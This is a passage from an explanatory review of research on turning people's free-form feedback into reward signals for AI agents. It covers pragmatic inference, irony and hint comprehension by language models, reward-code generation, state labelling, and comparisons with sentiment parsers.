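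Pairs of online workers played 813 games, producing 2,568 utterances. One player received a secret set of weights for eight flight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. The other had to book the best of three flights in each round, and could either guess or ask for another message. Some messages identified one flight and revealed little else ("i like the flight that is $64"). Others listed preferences at length, and many did some of both ("one stop that is short").

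The researchers tested the models on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. After each message, they checked how often the inferred weights picked the right flight from 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. A version that learned only from the requested flight was right 52.8% of the time, one that treated every message as a description of preferences was right 57.8% of the time, and the combined model was right 59.1% of the time. Most of the combined model's 6.3-point gain over the first came from using what the words revealed about preferences.

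People's messages were most useful early on, when they mentioned their strongest preferences, which the requested flight alone could not reveal. Later messages tended to repeat those preferences, while each newly requested flight still gave information about every feature. Lin and colleagues also found that always choosing the better of the two simpler versions, with hindsight, would have reached 62.9%, so the fixed half-and-half mixture left information unused. The hard cases were messages like "i like the cheap jetblue flight", which may express a lasting preference for JetBlue or merely identify a flight.

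### Do language models make these inferences on their own?

Both of these systems need an explicit model of the speaker, and Lin and colleagues had to train the parts of theirs on messages from their own task. A large language model may not need an explicit speaker model, because it has learned from a great many conversations in which people hint, exaggerate and joke.

*On the Same Wavelength?* tested this with a guessing game. A speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100). For the number 70, one person's clue was "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3. Across 100 such problems, the largest models came close to human accuracy, and the best model in each family had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess. Adding the speaker and listener equations did not significantly improve the models' understanding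 of clues, but it helped them choose better clues of their own. The models' written reasoning often already compared the clue with alternatives, much as L₁ does.

However, the models typically put too much of their probability on a few values, while people's answers spread over a range. For reward learning, getting this spread right matters almost as much as getting the average right, because a learner that is too confident in its first reading of a remark will give too little weight to later remarks.

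A model may also infer the right meaning without relying much on the utterance. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), two models with about 70 billion parameters correctly identified every inference from "some" to "not all" without seeing the sentence that implied it. The prior P(w) in Bayes' rule was enough. On implied meanings taken from natural sources, all but one of the models did worse than random guessing. An interpreter that relies on its prior will do well only with owners who want what most people want.

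*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this problem directly with a flight-booking task adapted from Lin and colleagues. It removes the free text, so the model sees only which of three flights a simulated user chose. After five rounds, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly predicted 81% of new choices. The best of eight language models predicted 58%, and human participants 47%. Most models barely improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* attributes this to simple rules of thumb, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest flight. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

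When Qiu and colleagues trained three smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes, the models' accuracy rose from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training on the users' true choices raised it only to 53–62%.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, extracted estimates of the user's preferences from the internal activity of one of these models. The estimates resembled the Bayesian program's, and altering them shifted the model's recommendations to some extent. The untrained model showed no such pattern. A language model can thus acquire something like an explicit estimate of a person's reward function, but this one did so only after training designed to produce it.

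### Irony, hints and varieties of English

Cao and colleagues tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about implied meaning, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Some used short scenarios written for the purpose, and others used dialogue from television comedies. The scores for irony varied enormously:

| Irony questions answered correctly | English, written scenarios | English, TV dialogue | Chinese, TV dialogue |
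|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 48% | 35% |
| Native speakers | – | 85% | 90% |

Only ten native speakers of each language took part, so the human figures are approximate. Still, the strongest model had no general difficulty with irony, while an older model that many researchers still use missed about half the irony in English dialogue. Every model did worse on the television dialogue than on the written scenarios when scores were averaged over irony, humour and implied meaning.

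When the models were wrong, they usually took the words at face value. In the Chinese dialogue, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors on irony but 15% of people's. These errors are especially harmful to a reward learner because reading ironic praise literally reverses the sign of the reward. Asking models to reason about the speaker's state of mind before answering made literal errors less common. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's overall English score from 67% to 71% but slightly lowered Gemini's.

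Results also varied by language. The four models from Chinese developers averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the four from American developers fell from 66% in English to 56% in Chinese. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that sarcasm detectors transfer poorly from some varieties of English, such as Australian, to others, such as Indian.

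Hints pose a different problem because they leave the request unstated. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) ranks requests by directness, from "Open the window" through "Can you open the window?" and "I wish we had some fresh air" to "The air feels stuffy". The last mentions neither the window nor any wish. According to *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), chatbot users named the action they wanted in 62.9% of task requests in 2023, but by 2025 they more often left it implied.

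Even recent models do worse when a request is hinted at rather than stated. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded requests to email assistants while keeping the task and the correct outcome the same. With indirect wording, GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell by 3.2 points on questions about an email archive, 10.7 points on office tasks and 22.4 points on longer conversations. In those conversations, the assistant left out required actions more often but did not take significantly more wrong ones. If feedback works the same way, a language model interpreting it is more likely to overlook a hinted criticism than to mistake it for praise.

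Chen and colleagues also converted the requests into four other varieties of English by applying grammatical rules. Accuracy on the archive questions fell by 2.6 to 3.9 points for all four. In the longer conversations, the drop was 14.7 points for Indian English and a statistically insignificant 6.8 for Nigerian English. These are worst-case figures, because the conversion used every documented feature of a variety at once, which few real speakers do.

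### Learning how one person talks

The owner's family will learn that "fine" means approval from one person and irritation from another. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn such differences. Two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, gave a builder instructions for stacking coloured blocks and sometimes left out a colour or a number. The builder could always fill Pia's gaps from context, for example by continuing with the same colour, but that guess was usually wrong for Lisa.

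GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 filled Pia's gaps sensibly in 89% to 98% of cases without being told how. On a four-point confidence scale, GPT-5.1 rated its guesses 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, and Gemini rated its own 0.28 points lower. Claude's ratings hardly changed.

The models did not act on this awareness. In a second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a clarifying question cost 5. The sensible strategy was to question Lisa and trust Pia. Over 20 rounds, Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions, Claude asked Lisa 9.5 and Pia 8.5, and GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built only 73% of the structures correctly. People did distinguish between the speakers. Those who asked any questions did so in 37% of Lisa's rounds and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them.

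## How does a language model turn feedback into reward information?

Designers who use a language model to interpret feedback must decide in advance what the model should return. It can label individual states, rate an action, rewrite the reward function or judge a whole attempt, and each format captures some kinds of remarks better than others.

### Labels for individual states

A state label marks one state as good or bad. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) used a language model to turn typed comments into such labels. Their agent crosses a grid of 50 squares in ten steps, moving right or up each time. It should follow a route that only the teacher can see. After each attempt, the teacher comments, a program updates the reward model, and the agent tries again.

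The method begins with context encoding, in which a program combines the comment with a list of the squares the agent visited and the names and positions of any landmarks. The landmarks are pictures of four household objects, such as a clock or a chair. An off-the-shelf image-recognition program identifies them. The model needs the list of squares to work out where the agent was at step 2, and the landmark positions to locate "above the clock".

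The researchers give the model the comment, its context and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that stays the same for every comment. The instructions are to classify the comment first, for example as a judgement of the route, an instruction or a description of the goal, and only then to choose squares. The order matters because "to the left of the lamp is good" could praise a square the agent visited or recommend one for next time. The system prompt also contains worked examples. The researchers use function calling, a feature that makes the model fill in predefined fields, so every answer is a list of squares, each marked 1 for good or 0 for bad.

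Small choices in the prompt can affect accuracy. The researchers name squares as in chess, with a letter for the column and a number for the row, because older models often confused the two numbers in a coordinate such as (2, 3).

Suppose the teacher writes, "Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Go above the clock." The model finds the squares for steps 1 and 2 in the list and labels them good. It treats the second sentence as an instruction, finds b3, the square above the clock, and labels it good too.

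For each square, the reward model keeps a beta distribution, which represents a range of plausible values between 0 and 1 for the probability that the square is good. Every square starts with Beta(0.5, 0.5), whose mean is 0.5 and whose shape favours values near 0 and 1, because a square is either on the route or off it. Each good label adds 1 to the first number and each bad label adds 1 to the second. The new mean is:

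mean = (0.5 + good labels) / (1 + all labels)

One good label gives a mean of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so all three squares move from 0.5 to 0.75, including b3, which the agent has never visited. A bad label would have given 0.25, and one label of each kind would bring the mean back to 0.5.

The agent then calculates the ten-step route with the highest expected total. A route through all three squares totals 5.75, while one through ten unlabelled squares totals 5, so the agent now heads for b3. A reward that only scored the squares on the last attempt could not have led the agent there.

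These labels leave the squares the teacher did not mention at 0.5, unlike a sentiment score for the whole attempt. A human listener might also suspect that step 3 was wrong, since the teacher stopped at step 2. The output format allows the model to add that label, but whether it does depends on the model and the prompt.

A label of 0 or 1 cannot record how bad a state is, so "the last step is horrible" has the same effect as a mild complaint about that step. The model also has to turn a general rule into labels for individual states. If the cleaning robot's owner says, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", the model has to label every kitchen square, whereas one feature weight would cover them all.

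When there are too many states to list, a neural network can generalise from labelled examples. The researchers tried this with a Rubik's cube whose front face should show a particular pattern. If a teacher says that the top right corner should be orange instead of red, the language model can write out the corrected face square by square and label it good, even though the agent has not produced it.

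Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. A comment such as "Go to the left of the blue circle" specifies only where the fingertip should be, so a program fills in the rest of the state, including the joint angles, with values drawn at random from recorded states. The resulting state can be physically impossible, because the joint angles determine where the fingertip is.

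The method needs no sentiment word list or search patterns, but much of it still depends on the task. The researchers wrote a new system prompt for each of their three environments, work they compare to designing a reward function by hand.

They also found that the people teaching the agent needed instructions. One participant told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, although the model had no information about either. The researchers therefore asked participants not to mention the path or the star, compare attempts, or dictate movements such as "turn right later". Their reward model scores states and cannot store a preference for an action, although they expect a different prompt could add that ability.

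### A judgement, a correction and the next move

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2024) describes ECLAIR, a system that taught a small wheeled robot to fetch a cube and put it down in a set place on a grid of 25 squares. The robot can move in four directions, pick up the cube and put it down. Teachers can speak after each action. A speech-recognition program transcribes what they say, so the language model receives the words without the tone of voice.

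The prompt pairs the transcript with the action the robot has just taken. Suppose the robot has moved left and the teacher says, "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!" The model returns three items:

- evaluative feedback: −1, for the move to the left
- corrective feedback: right, the move the robot should have made
- guidance: up, the move it should make next

If the teacher says nothing about one of these, the model returns "None" for it.

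ECLAIR uses the judgement and the correction to update action values. An action value, Q(s, a), normally estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The robot has 300 of them, because it can be on any of 25 squares, with or without the cube, and can choose among six actions. The two updates are:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (h − Q(s, a))

Q′(s, a_c) = Q(s, a_c) + α × (1 − Q(s, a_c))

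Here h is the teacher's judgement, a_c is the action the teacher recommends in hindsight, and α is the learning rate, which controls how far one remark moves the estimate. If α is 0.5 and both values start at 0, one remark changes the value of going left to 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5 and the value of going right to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. If the robot makes the same mistake again and gets the same remark, the values become −0.75 and 0.75. After just one remark, the robot will prefer going right from that square, although it has never tried it there.

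Guidance changes neither value. It overrides the policy once:

π(s_{t+1}) = a_g

In the next state, s_{t+1}, the robot takes the recommended action, a_g, which is "up" in this example. The advice has a lasting effect only if the teacher then praises the action, which raises its value through the first formula.

Neither formula has a term for later rewards, so the teacher's judgement replaces the total reward that an action value normally estimates. This works if teachers judge each move by whether it leads towards the goal, but less well if they rate improvement, as the people who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dogs did.

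ECLAIR can also learn what to do without learning the teacher's goal. If the teacher chose a new destination for the cube, many of the 300 values would be wrong, but an agent with a reward for reaching the destination could plan a new route as soon as someone changed that one reward.

Descriptive feedback doesn't fit the format either. The kitchen remark is about a place, so the model has to return it as a judgement of the last action or leave it out.

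The researchers wrote the task description, the list of actions, the definitions of the three kinds of feedback, and a parser that turns the model's answer into numbers. They also supplied examples, but removing them made little difference in a test with 20 remarks.

### A reward function that the model rewrites

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the whole reward function as a short computer program. An expert first describes the simulated world in Python code, listing the objects, their measurable properties and the available functions. The user adds a goal in ordinary language. GPT-4 then writes code that calculates a reward at every step. A program runs this code to catch errors, and the agent trains on the rewards it calculates.

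Afterwards the user watches a video of the agent and comments. The next prompt contains the old code, a description of what the agent did, the user's suggestion, and an instruction to write a better version.

In one task, a robot arm had to place cube A on cube B and let go. The first reward function gave 5 points for each step in which the stack was finished. Until then, the arm could earn up to 1 point for being close to cube A, 1 for gripping it and up to 1 for holding it in the right place. The trained arm put the cube in place but did not let go, so the user wrote, "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B."

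The first version of the code already favoured letting go of the cube, since holding it in place earned about 3 points and a finished stack earned 5. But the arm risked losing 2 of those 3 points between opening its gripper and the cube coming to rest, so the goal was right but hard to learn from the reward. The comment led the model to increase the incentive to let go. The revised code gave about 5 points a step for holding the cube still in the right place and 10 for a finished stack.

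In another task, the comment clarified the goal. The instruction was for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, but it did not specify which way up. After seeing the result, the user specified the position of the torso, and the robot took that position under the next reward function.

When GPT-4 was given an expert's reward function for a similar task as an example, the success rate for stacking cubes rose from zero to nearly 100% within two comments. Without such an example, the improvement was smaller. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, using only the video and a graph of the agent's progress. Most robot owners would not know to ask for a "denser reward", as the second comment did. This is a technical term for a reward that gives points more often along the way.

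*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code, so nobody has to write a separate description. In the automatic version, GPT-4 proposes 16 reward functions at a time, and a program trains an agent with each. The program then selects the one that does best on a fitness function, a measure of success that the designer supplies. GPT-4 receives statistics on how the value of each part of that reward function changed during training and proposes 16 more. Eureka's reward functions outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

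Some aims, such as running with a stable gait, are hard to express as a fitness function. For these, Ma and colleagues had a person comment on the behaviour in words. They published the full exchange for a simulated humanoid that was learning to run:

1. The first reward function favoured speed, and the humanoid moved in squat jumps.
2. After a comment, GPT-4 added rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright. The humanoid now waddled like a duck, with its torso low.
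3. GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso and a bonus for height. The humanoid hopped on one foot.
4. GPT-4 penalised unequal use of the legs, but it also deleted the low-torso penalty and the height bonus. The person noticed that the penalty was missing and asked for it back.
5. GPT-4 restored the penalty but not the bonus.

Twenty people then compared videos of this humanoid and a slightly faster one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward function. A large majority preferred the humanoid whose reward function took the comments into account.

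The reward function was written in readable code, so the person could spot the missing penalty, but most household users could not read the code. Readable code can also be wrong. From the second version on, the reward function penalized having both feet off the ground, which GPT-4 had added to discourage jumping, even though human runners have both feet off the ground in every stride.

Eureka produced better reward functions when it started from human-written ones, even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suspect that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward, so they suggest dividing the work between people and language models.

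Code can state a general rule directly. For the kitchen remark, one line could subtract points whenever the robot and its owner are both in the kitchen, as long as the program has a variable for the owner's location. If there is no such variable, the model may invent one. Xie and colleagues checked 200 reward functions by hand and found that 2% to 3% referred to properties that did not exist. Running the code reveals this kind of error, but not a rule that misstates what the person wants.

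Xie and colleagues' method also requires a new round of training for each comment, which took between half an hour and ten hours for tasks like stacking cubes. ECLAIR instead applies a comment before the robot's next move.

Newer work on reward code has mostly automated the criticism. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reviews several such systems, including CARD, in which a "Coder" writes the reward function and an "Evaluator" analyses the agent's attempts. In the paper's own system, LEARN-Opt, language models also devise the measures of success from a written description of the machine and its task. LEARN-Opt matched or outperformed Eureka with less prior information. However, the average reward function it produced failed, so finding a good one took several runs.

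In LEARN-Opt, the person gives no input after the initial description. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues note that people often find it easier to criticise an outcome than to state a goal precisely, which is a reason to keep them involved. Someone who asks for a running robot is unlikely to think of ruling out a duck walk, but can object after seeing one.

### Judging outcomes against a stated aim

A language model can also supply the reward itself. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the user describes an aim or gives examples of it before training. One aim was for the agent to be a versatile negotiator.

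After each practice negotiation, a program builds a prompt containing a description of the task, the user's aim, a text account of the outcome, and a question asking whether the outcome meets the aim. The language model, GPT-3, answers in text. A parser written for that task converts the answer into a whole number, which becomes the agent's reward. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, a 2024 survey, calls this the first study to use a large language model for reward design. It reports that the agents' behaviour matched users' aims according to both automatic measures and human users.

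Direct judgement differs from interpreting feedback because the language model evaluates the attempt. In ECLAIR, the teacher has already judged the action wrong, and the model only has to interpret the teacher's remark. If it misreads one remark, the teacher can object again after the next move. With direct judgement, the model's interpretation of versatility affects the reward for every practice negotiation, and the user has no regular opportunity to disagree. Similarly, if an owner asked a robot to "stay out of my way", the model would have to judge whether a robot behind the sofa is in the way.

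Martín-Urcelay and colleagues criticise the method because a yes-or-no answer carries little information. Giving one number for a whole negotiation also leaves credit assignment unsolved. But the model can judge thousands of attempts without further effort from the user, so each answer's limited information matters less than it would with a human rater.

The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related system, Lafite-RL, in which a language model gives rewards while the agent is still acting. One prompt explains the situation and another explains how to evaluate behaviour. The model's rewards imitate a human trainer's feedback, but no person gives feedback during training for the system to interpret.

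### Numerical signals for an agent that never handles language

Search-and-rescue robots may receive new reports from people while they work. In *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making*, Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) propose putting a separate program, LUCIFER, between the people and the robot. A language model in LUCIFER turns each report into entries that contain a thing, a category such as "hazard", "safe zone" or "victim", and a location. To work out what an expression like "the restaurant" refers to, it consults a knowledge base that the designers prepared.

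LUCIFER then converts these entries into three kinds of signal:

- a policy prior, which scores each available action
- a reward potential, which scores each location
- a constraint, which limits the actions the agent may choose

Suppose a report places a hazard at the bakery. Actions that lead towards the bakery receive lower scores, and the location itself becomes less attractive. The constraint removes any move that would end there. In symbols, if U(x) contains the actions available at location x, f(x, u) is the location that action u leads to, and X_u contains the undesirable locations, the agent may choose only from:

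U′(x) = {u in U(x) : f(x, u) is not in X_u}

A fourth signal recommends the agent's next information-gathering action. A different part of LUCIFER produces this signal from records of the agent's earlier attempts, not from people's reports.

In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' method, the agent also receives only numbers. LUCIFER adds an interface that stays the same for any kind of agent. Panagopoulos and colleagues connected it to a reinforcement learner and to a route planner that does not learn, both in a simulated rescue mission on a small grid. The signals from reports raised the share of missions completed without hitting a hazard from 16.5% to 61.9% for the learner and from 2.5% to 25% for the planner. Adding the recommendations for gathering information raised these figures to 66.5% and 100%.

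Engineers can also check whether a failure began when the report was interpreted or when the agent made its decisions. Panagopoulos and colleagues tested the interpretation step separately on reports with hesitations and self-corrections, such as naming the bank and then changing it to the bakery. Qwen3 8B, a small language model, scored 100%, while a parser with hand-written rules scored 20.8%. Such parsers tended to keep the place the speaker had withdrawn. In the scoring, each invented entry cancelled two correct answers.

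Mistakes are harder to undo when they produce a constraint than when they produce a low score. If the model puts a hazard in the wrong place, the agent never goes there and cannot learn that it is safe. LUCIFER also applies each report as it arrives and has no system for resolving contradictions or letting old reports expire.

Reports of this kind describe the world, while feedback expresses the speaker's preferences. When someone reports a fire at the bakery, the agent learns a fact, and its designers have already decided that it should avoid hazards. The household robot, by contrast, has to learn what to avoid. A designer could add a category for places the owner dislikes, but the resulting constraint would ban the robot from the kitchen even when the owner was out.

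The formats compare as follows:

| What the language model returns | What people still build | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for states | A prompt for each environment, a way to name states and landmarks, and instructions for teachers | Easy on a small grid, where anyone can compare a label with the comment; harder once a neural network generalises from the labels |
| A judgement, a correction and the next action | The lists of states and actions, the prompt, the parser and the update rules | Easy for a single remark; harder for the finished table of values, which does not record the reasons behind them |
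| Reward code | A description of the environment or its source code, a simulator, and often a measure of success | Every term is visible, but only to people who can read code |
| A verdict on an outcome | The stated aim, a text account of each outcome, the question and the parser | The aim and each verdict are visible, but a yes or no gives no reasons |
| Entries that become numerical signals | The categories, the knowledge base and the rules that turn entries into signals | Easy to check each entry against the report; the effect on behaviour depends on the agent |

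## Do language models do better than sentiment parsers when tested?

Researchers can test language models and sentiment parsers in two ways. They can check whether a program correctly identifies the writer's opinion in a text, or they can train an agent on the program's output and check what the agent learns. A program that does well on the first test may still do badly on the second. For example, it can correctly classify "It is terrible" as strong criticism, but that label doesn't identify which step the agent should change.

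### Word lists and whole sentences

VADER, the word-list scorer that Sumers and colleagues used, is very fast but less accurate than programs that take context into account. *Multimodal Sentiment and Emotion Analysis Framework for Personalized Health Coaching Messages* tested VADER and RoBERTa, a small neural network related to BERT, on computer-generated messages. VADER classified the tone of 69% of them correctly and took less than a millisecond per message. RoBERTa classified 88% correctly and took about ten milliseconds per message.

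A large language model is not always closer to human judgement than a word list. In *Public Health Discussions on Social Media*, researchers hand-coded YouTube comments and kept the 5,533 that were clearly positive or negative, of which 88% were negative. VADER scored 56% as negative, ChatGPT 4.0 scored 98%, and LIWC, another word-list tool, scored 82%. These are only totals, so even LIWC may have labelled many individual comments wrongly. But ChatGPT must have labelled most of the positive comments negative, and a reward learner with that bias would miss most of the praise it received.

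Language models can also use context that VADER cannot. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) gave GPT models each Reddit comment together with the post it answered, but gave VADER only the comment, because VADER would have scored the words of the post as well. A robot's owner also relies on context when giving feedback, since "not there" can't be interpreted without a record of where the robot went.

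### Small models trained to find the target

Aspect-based sentiment analysis is closer to the robot's problem because it also identifies the target of an opinion. In these tests, the main alternatives to the language model are small neural networks that researchers have fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples of one task.

Liskowski and Jankowski (2026), in *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs*, tested an easier version of the task, in which the program is given the aspect and judges only the sentiment. On a mixture of 17 public datasets, their fine-tuned model with 395 million parameters was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4o and 83.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The gap was much smaller on an older set of restaurant reviews, where the three models scored 89.3%, 87.2% and 87.9% respectively. Some of the small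 model's advantage may come from learning the annotators' habits, since Liskowski and Jankowski found that datasets use the label "neutral" inconsistently.

The result held with a newer model. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, used 10,000 artificial course reviews and 20 possible aspects, such as workload and exam fairness. BERT, trained on 8,000 of the reviews, had an F1 score of 0.276 for finding the aspects. GPT-5.2, given no examples, scored 0.252, and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.233. Marking every aspect as present would have scored 0.183. BERT also made smaller errors in judging the sentiment of the aspects it found.

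The scores were low partly because the labels were poor. A language model had written each review to fit a preset list of opinions, and an audit found that on average only 58% of a review's labels matched its text. A program that reads such a review correctly loses points for leaving out opinions that are in the labels but not in the text. BERT may have had an advantage because it could learn from the training reviews which labels tended to go with which kinds of text.

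The best results for prompting come from Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Is All You Need*. They used Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters that can run on a consumer graphics card. It had to find each aspect's wording, category and sentiment, and an answer counted only if all three were correct. In one version, the model answered each question six times, listing the three items in a different order each time. A program then took a majority vote among the five most confident answers. The scores below are for restaurant reviews:

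| Method | Labelled examples | F1 (out of 100) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, one answer | 0 | 40.5 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4, one answer | 100 | 65.3 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 4, vote | 0 | 40.9 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4, vote | 100 | 70.5 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned T5, a small model | about 1,000 | 64.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 4 | about 1,000 | 72.4 | 0.08 |

The voting method scored 63.3 with only ten examples. But Hellwig and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between methods, and the fine-tuned T5 models still scored higher on online course reviews. The researchers also could not rule out that Gemma's original training data included some of the test reviews.

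People who have the data still usually fine-tune a model. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with more than 400 participants in which most systems used fine-tuned neural networks, including large language models. The systems had to rate each opinion from 1 to 9 for how positive it was, and again for how excited the writer sounded. A reward learner could use these separate ratings to avoid counting excitement as approval. The task remained difficult, especially in languages with little training data.

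A household robot has almost no labelled examples, which favours prompting a large language model over fine-tuning a small one. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) cites an evaluation on 26 datasets in which large language models trailed fine-tuned small ones on complex tasks but did much better when labelled examples were scarce. With a thousand labelled remarks about kitchens and charging points, a small model might do as well.

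### Cost and speed

Small models are much cheaper for large volumes of text. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted survey answers into 16 categories. GPT-3.5 took six hours to process 10,000 answers, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa took 12 minutes. Combining the two models gave an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 alone.

These savings matter less when one person is teaching one agent. *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average cost of $0.022 per review with GPT-4. At that price, interpreting a few hundred comments would cost less than $20. Privacy may be a larger concern in a home, because using a cloud-based model means sending the owner's remarks outside the house. *Generative Models Enhanced by Sequence Labelling and Aspect-Code Switching Improve Cross-lingual Aspect-Based* (2026)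 mentions this problem along with slower responses.

### Robots that learn from free-form remarks

Tests in which the feedback trains an agent are harder to run, because people have to watch the agent and respond. Tarakli and colleagues ran an early one in 2024 with ECLAIR, their system for teaching a small wheeled robot to fetch a cube. Twelve people each taught the robot in two sessions, in random order. In one they spoke to it, and in the other they used two buttons labelled "correct" and "wrong", with TAMER as the learning method. Each session had eight attempts of up to 15 moves.

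When teachers gave spoken feedback through ECLAIR, the robot performed almost as well as an expert from the first few attempts. When they used TAMER's buttons, it began to succeed only towards the end. Tarakli and colleagues report that ECLAIR was over 70% more effective across the session (p < 0.0001), although their graph of the results covers only ten people. Teachers gave ECLAIR more feedback than TAMER in the first two attempts and less from the third onwards. Most of the spoken feedback was judgements and advice about the next move, and corrections were much rarer.

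Some of the early success probably came from the teacher, because the robot obeyed any advice about its next move. The later attempts are better evidence of learning, because the robot kept performing well as advice fell towards zero.

The comparison also changed both how teachers gave feedback and what they could express. Teachers who spoke could name the right action, while those with buttons could only approve or disapprove. Adding six buttons, one for each of the robot's actions, might have produced much of the same improvement without a language model. The experiment therefore supports giving teachers more ways to help, but it doesn't show that a language model interprets speech better than a parser.

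The researchers also translated their 20 test remarks into Arabic, French, Italian and Spanish and found no significant difference in how accurately the model interpreted them. Rewording the prompt also made little difference. With so few remarks, each mistake changes the accuracy by five percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate decline in one language.

Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) also collected free-form comments in a larger study, *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning with Human*. They had GPT-4.1 write code for the gestures that a humanoid robot makes while speaking. In each of five rounds, 50 new participants watched videos, rated the gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add comments such as "arms barely moved". Between rounds, a language model summarised the comments on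 each gesture and added the summary to the prompt for the next version. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on comparisons between higher-rated and lower-rated gestures.

Ratings were significantly higher in the fifth round than in the first on all three measures. The relevance of gestures that accompanied encouraging phrases, for example, rose from 2.00 to 2.78. When Lee and colleagues tested the two methods separately, adding past feedback to the prompt produced the largest gains. But that feedback included average ratings as well as comments, so the value of the comments alone is unclear. The model also overcorrected in response to some comments. After people criticised the arm movements in the first round, it largely stopped moving the robot's arms.

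### The gridworld study

Neither of those studies included a sentiment baseline, but Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did. Their agent had to follow a hidden route across a grid in ten steps, and GPT-4o turned teachers' comments into labels marking squares as good or bad.

The 26 participants, most of them university students, received $10 for about half an hour. Each gave two kinds of feedback, in random order. The first kind was comments for the language model, written with or without instructions on how to phrase them. The second was either an overall verdict, which a sentiment scorer turned into a number, or a choice of the better of two routes. In each experiment, a participant gave four rounds of feedback on one room with its own hidden route. The participants completed 193 experiments, which produced 772 pieces of feedback.

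The experiment also included two simulated teachers who knew the route and never made mistakes. One gave the agent a single total for its whole attempt, based on how many of its steps were on the route. The other gave a correct label for every square the agent had visited.

The table shows how often the agent followed the hidden route exactly after four rounds. The last column compares the number of wrong steps with the number in the instructed group. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

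| Feedback | Experiments | Exact success | p-value against instructed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from instructed teachers | 51 | 25.5% | – |
| Comments from uninstructed teachers | 45 | 0% | 0.0009 |
| Overall verdicts, scored for sentiment | 41 | 0% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Choices between two routes | 56 | 0% | 0.0024 |
| Simulated: correct total for each attempt | 50 | 0% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Simulated: correct label for each visited square | 50 | 25.0% | 0.18 |

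Exact success is a strict measure, because one wrong step counts as failure. On average, the instructed group's error fell to about a third of its starting value and was less than half the sentiment group's error.

The uninstructed group also made significantly fewer errors than the sentiment group (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶), but not significantly fewer than the group that chose between routes (p = 0.55). People in the uninstructed group wrote an average of 17 words per comment, but taught the agent about as much as they would have by picking one of two pictures.

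The p-values are probably too small because the tests treat every experiment as independent, even though the same person often taught the agent in several rooms. A few unusually clear writers could therefore have affected many results. The difference between the instructed and sentiment groups is so large that it would probably remain significant after a correction, but the difference between the instructed and comparison groups is less likely to.

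### What instructions changed

The instructions were two short paragraphs that listed three things to avoid and two that worked well. Teachers could refer to a position in the attempt, as in "step number 6 is good", or to a place near the furniture, as in "You should go to the left of the couch". They could also explain which places were good or bad.

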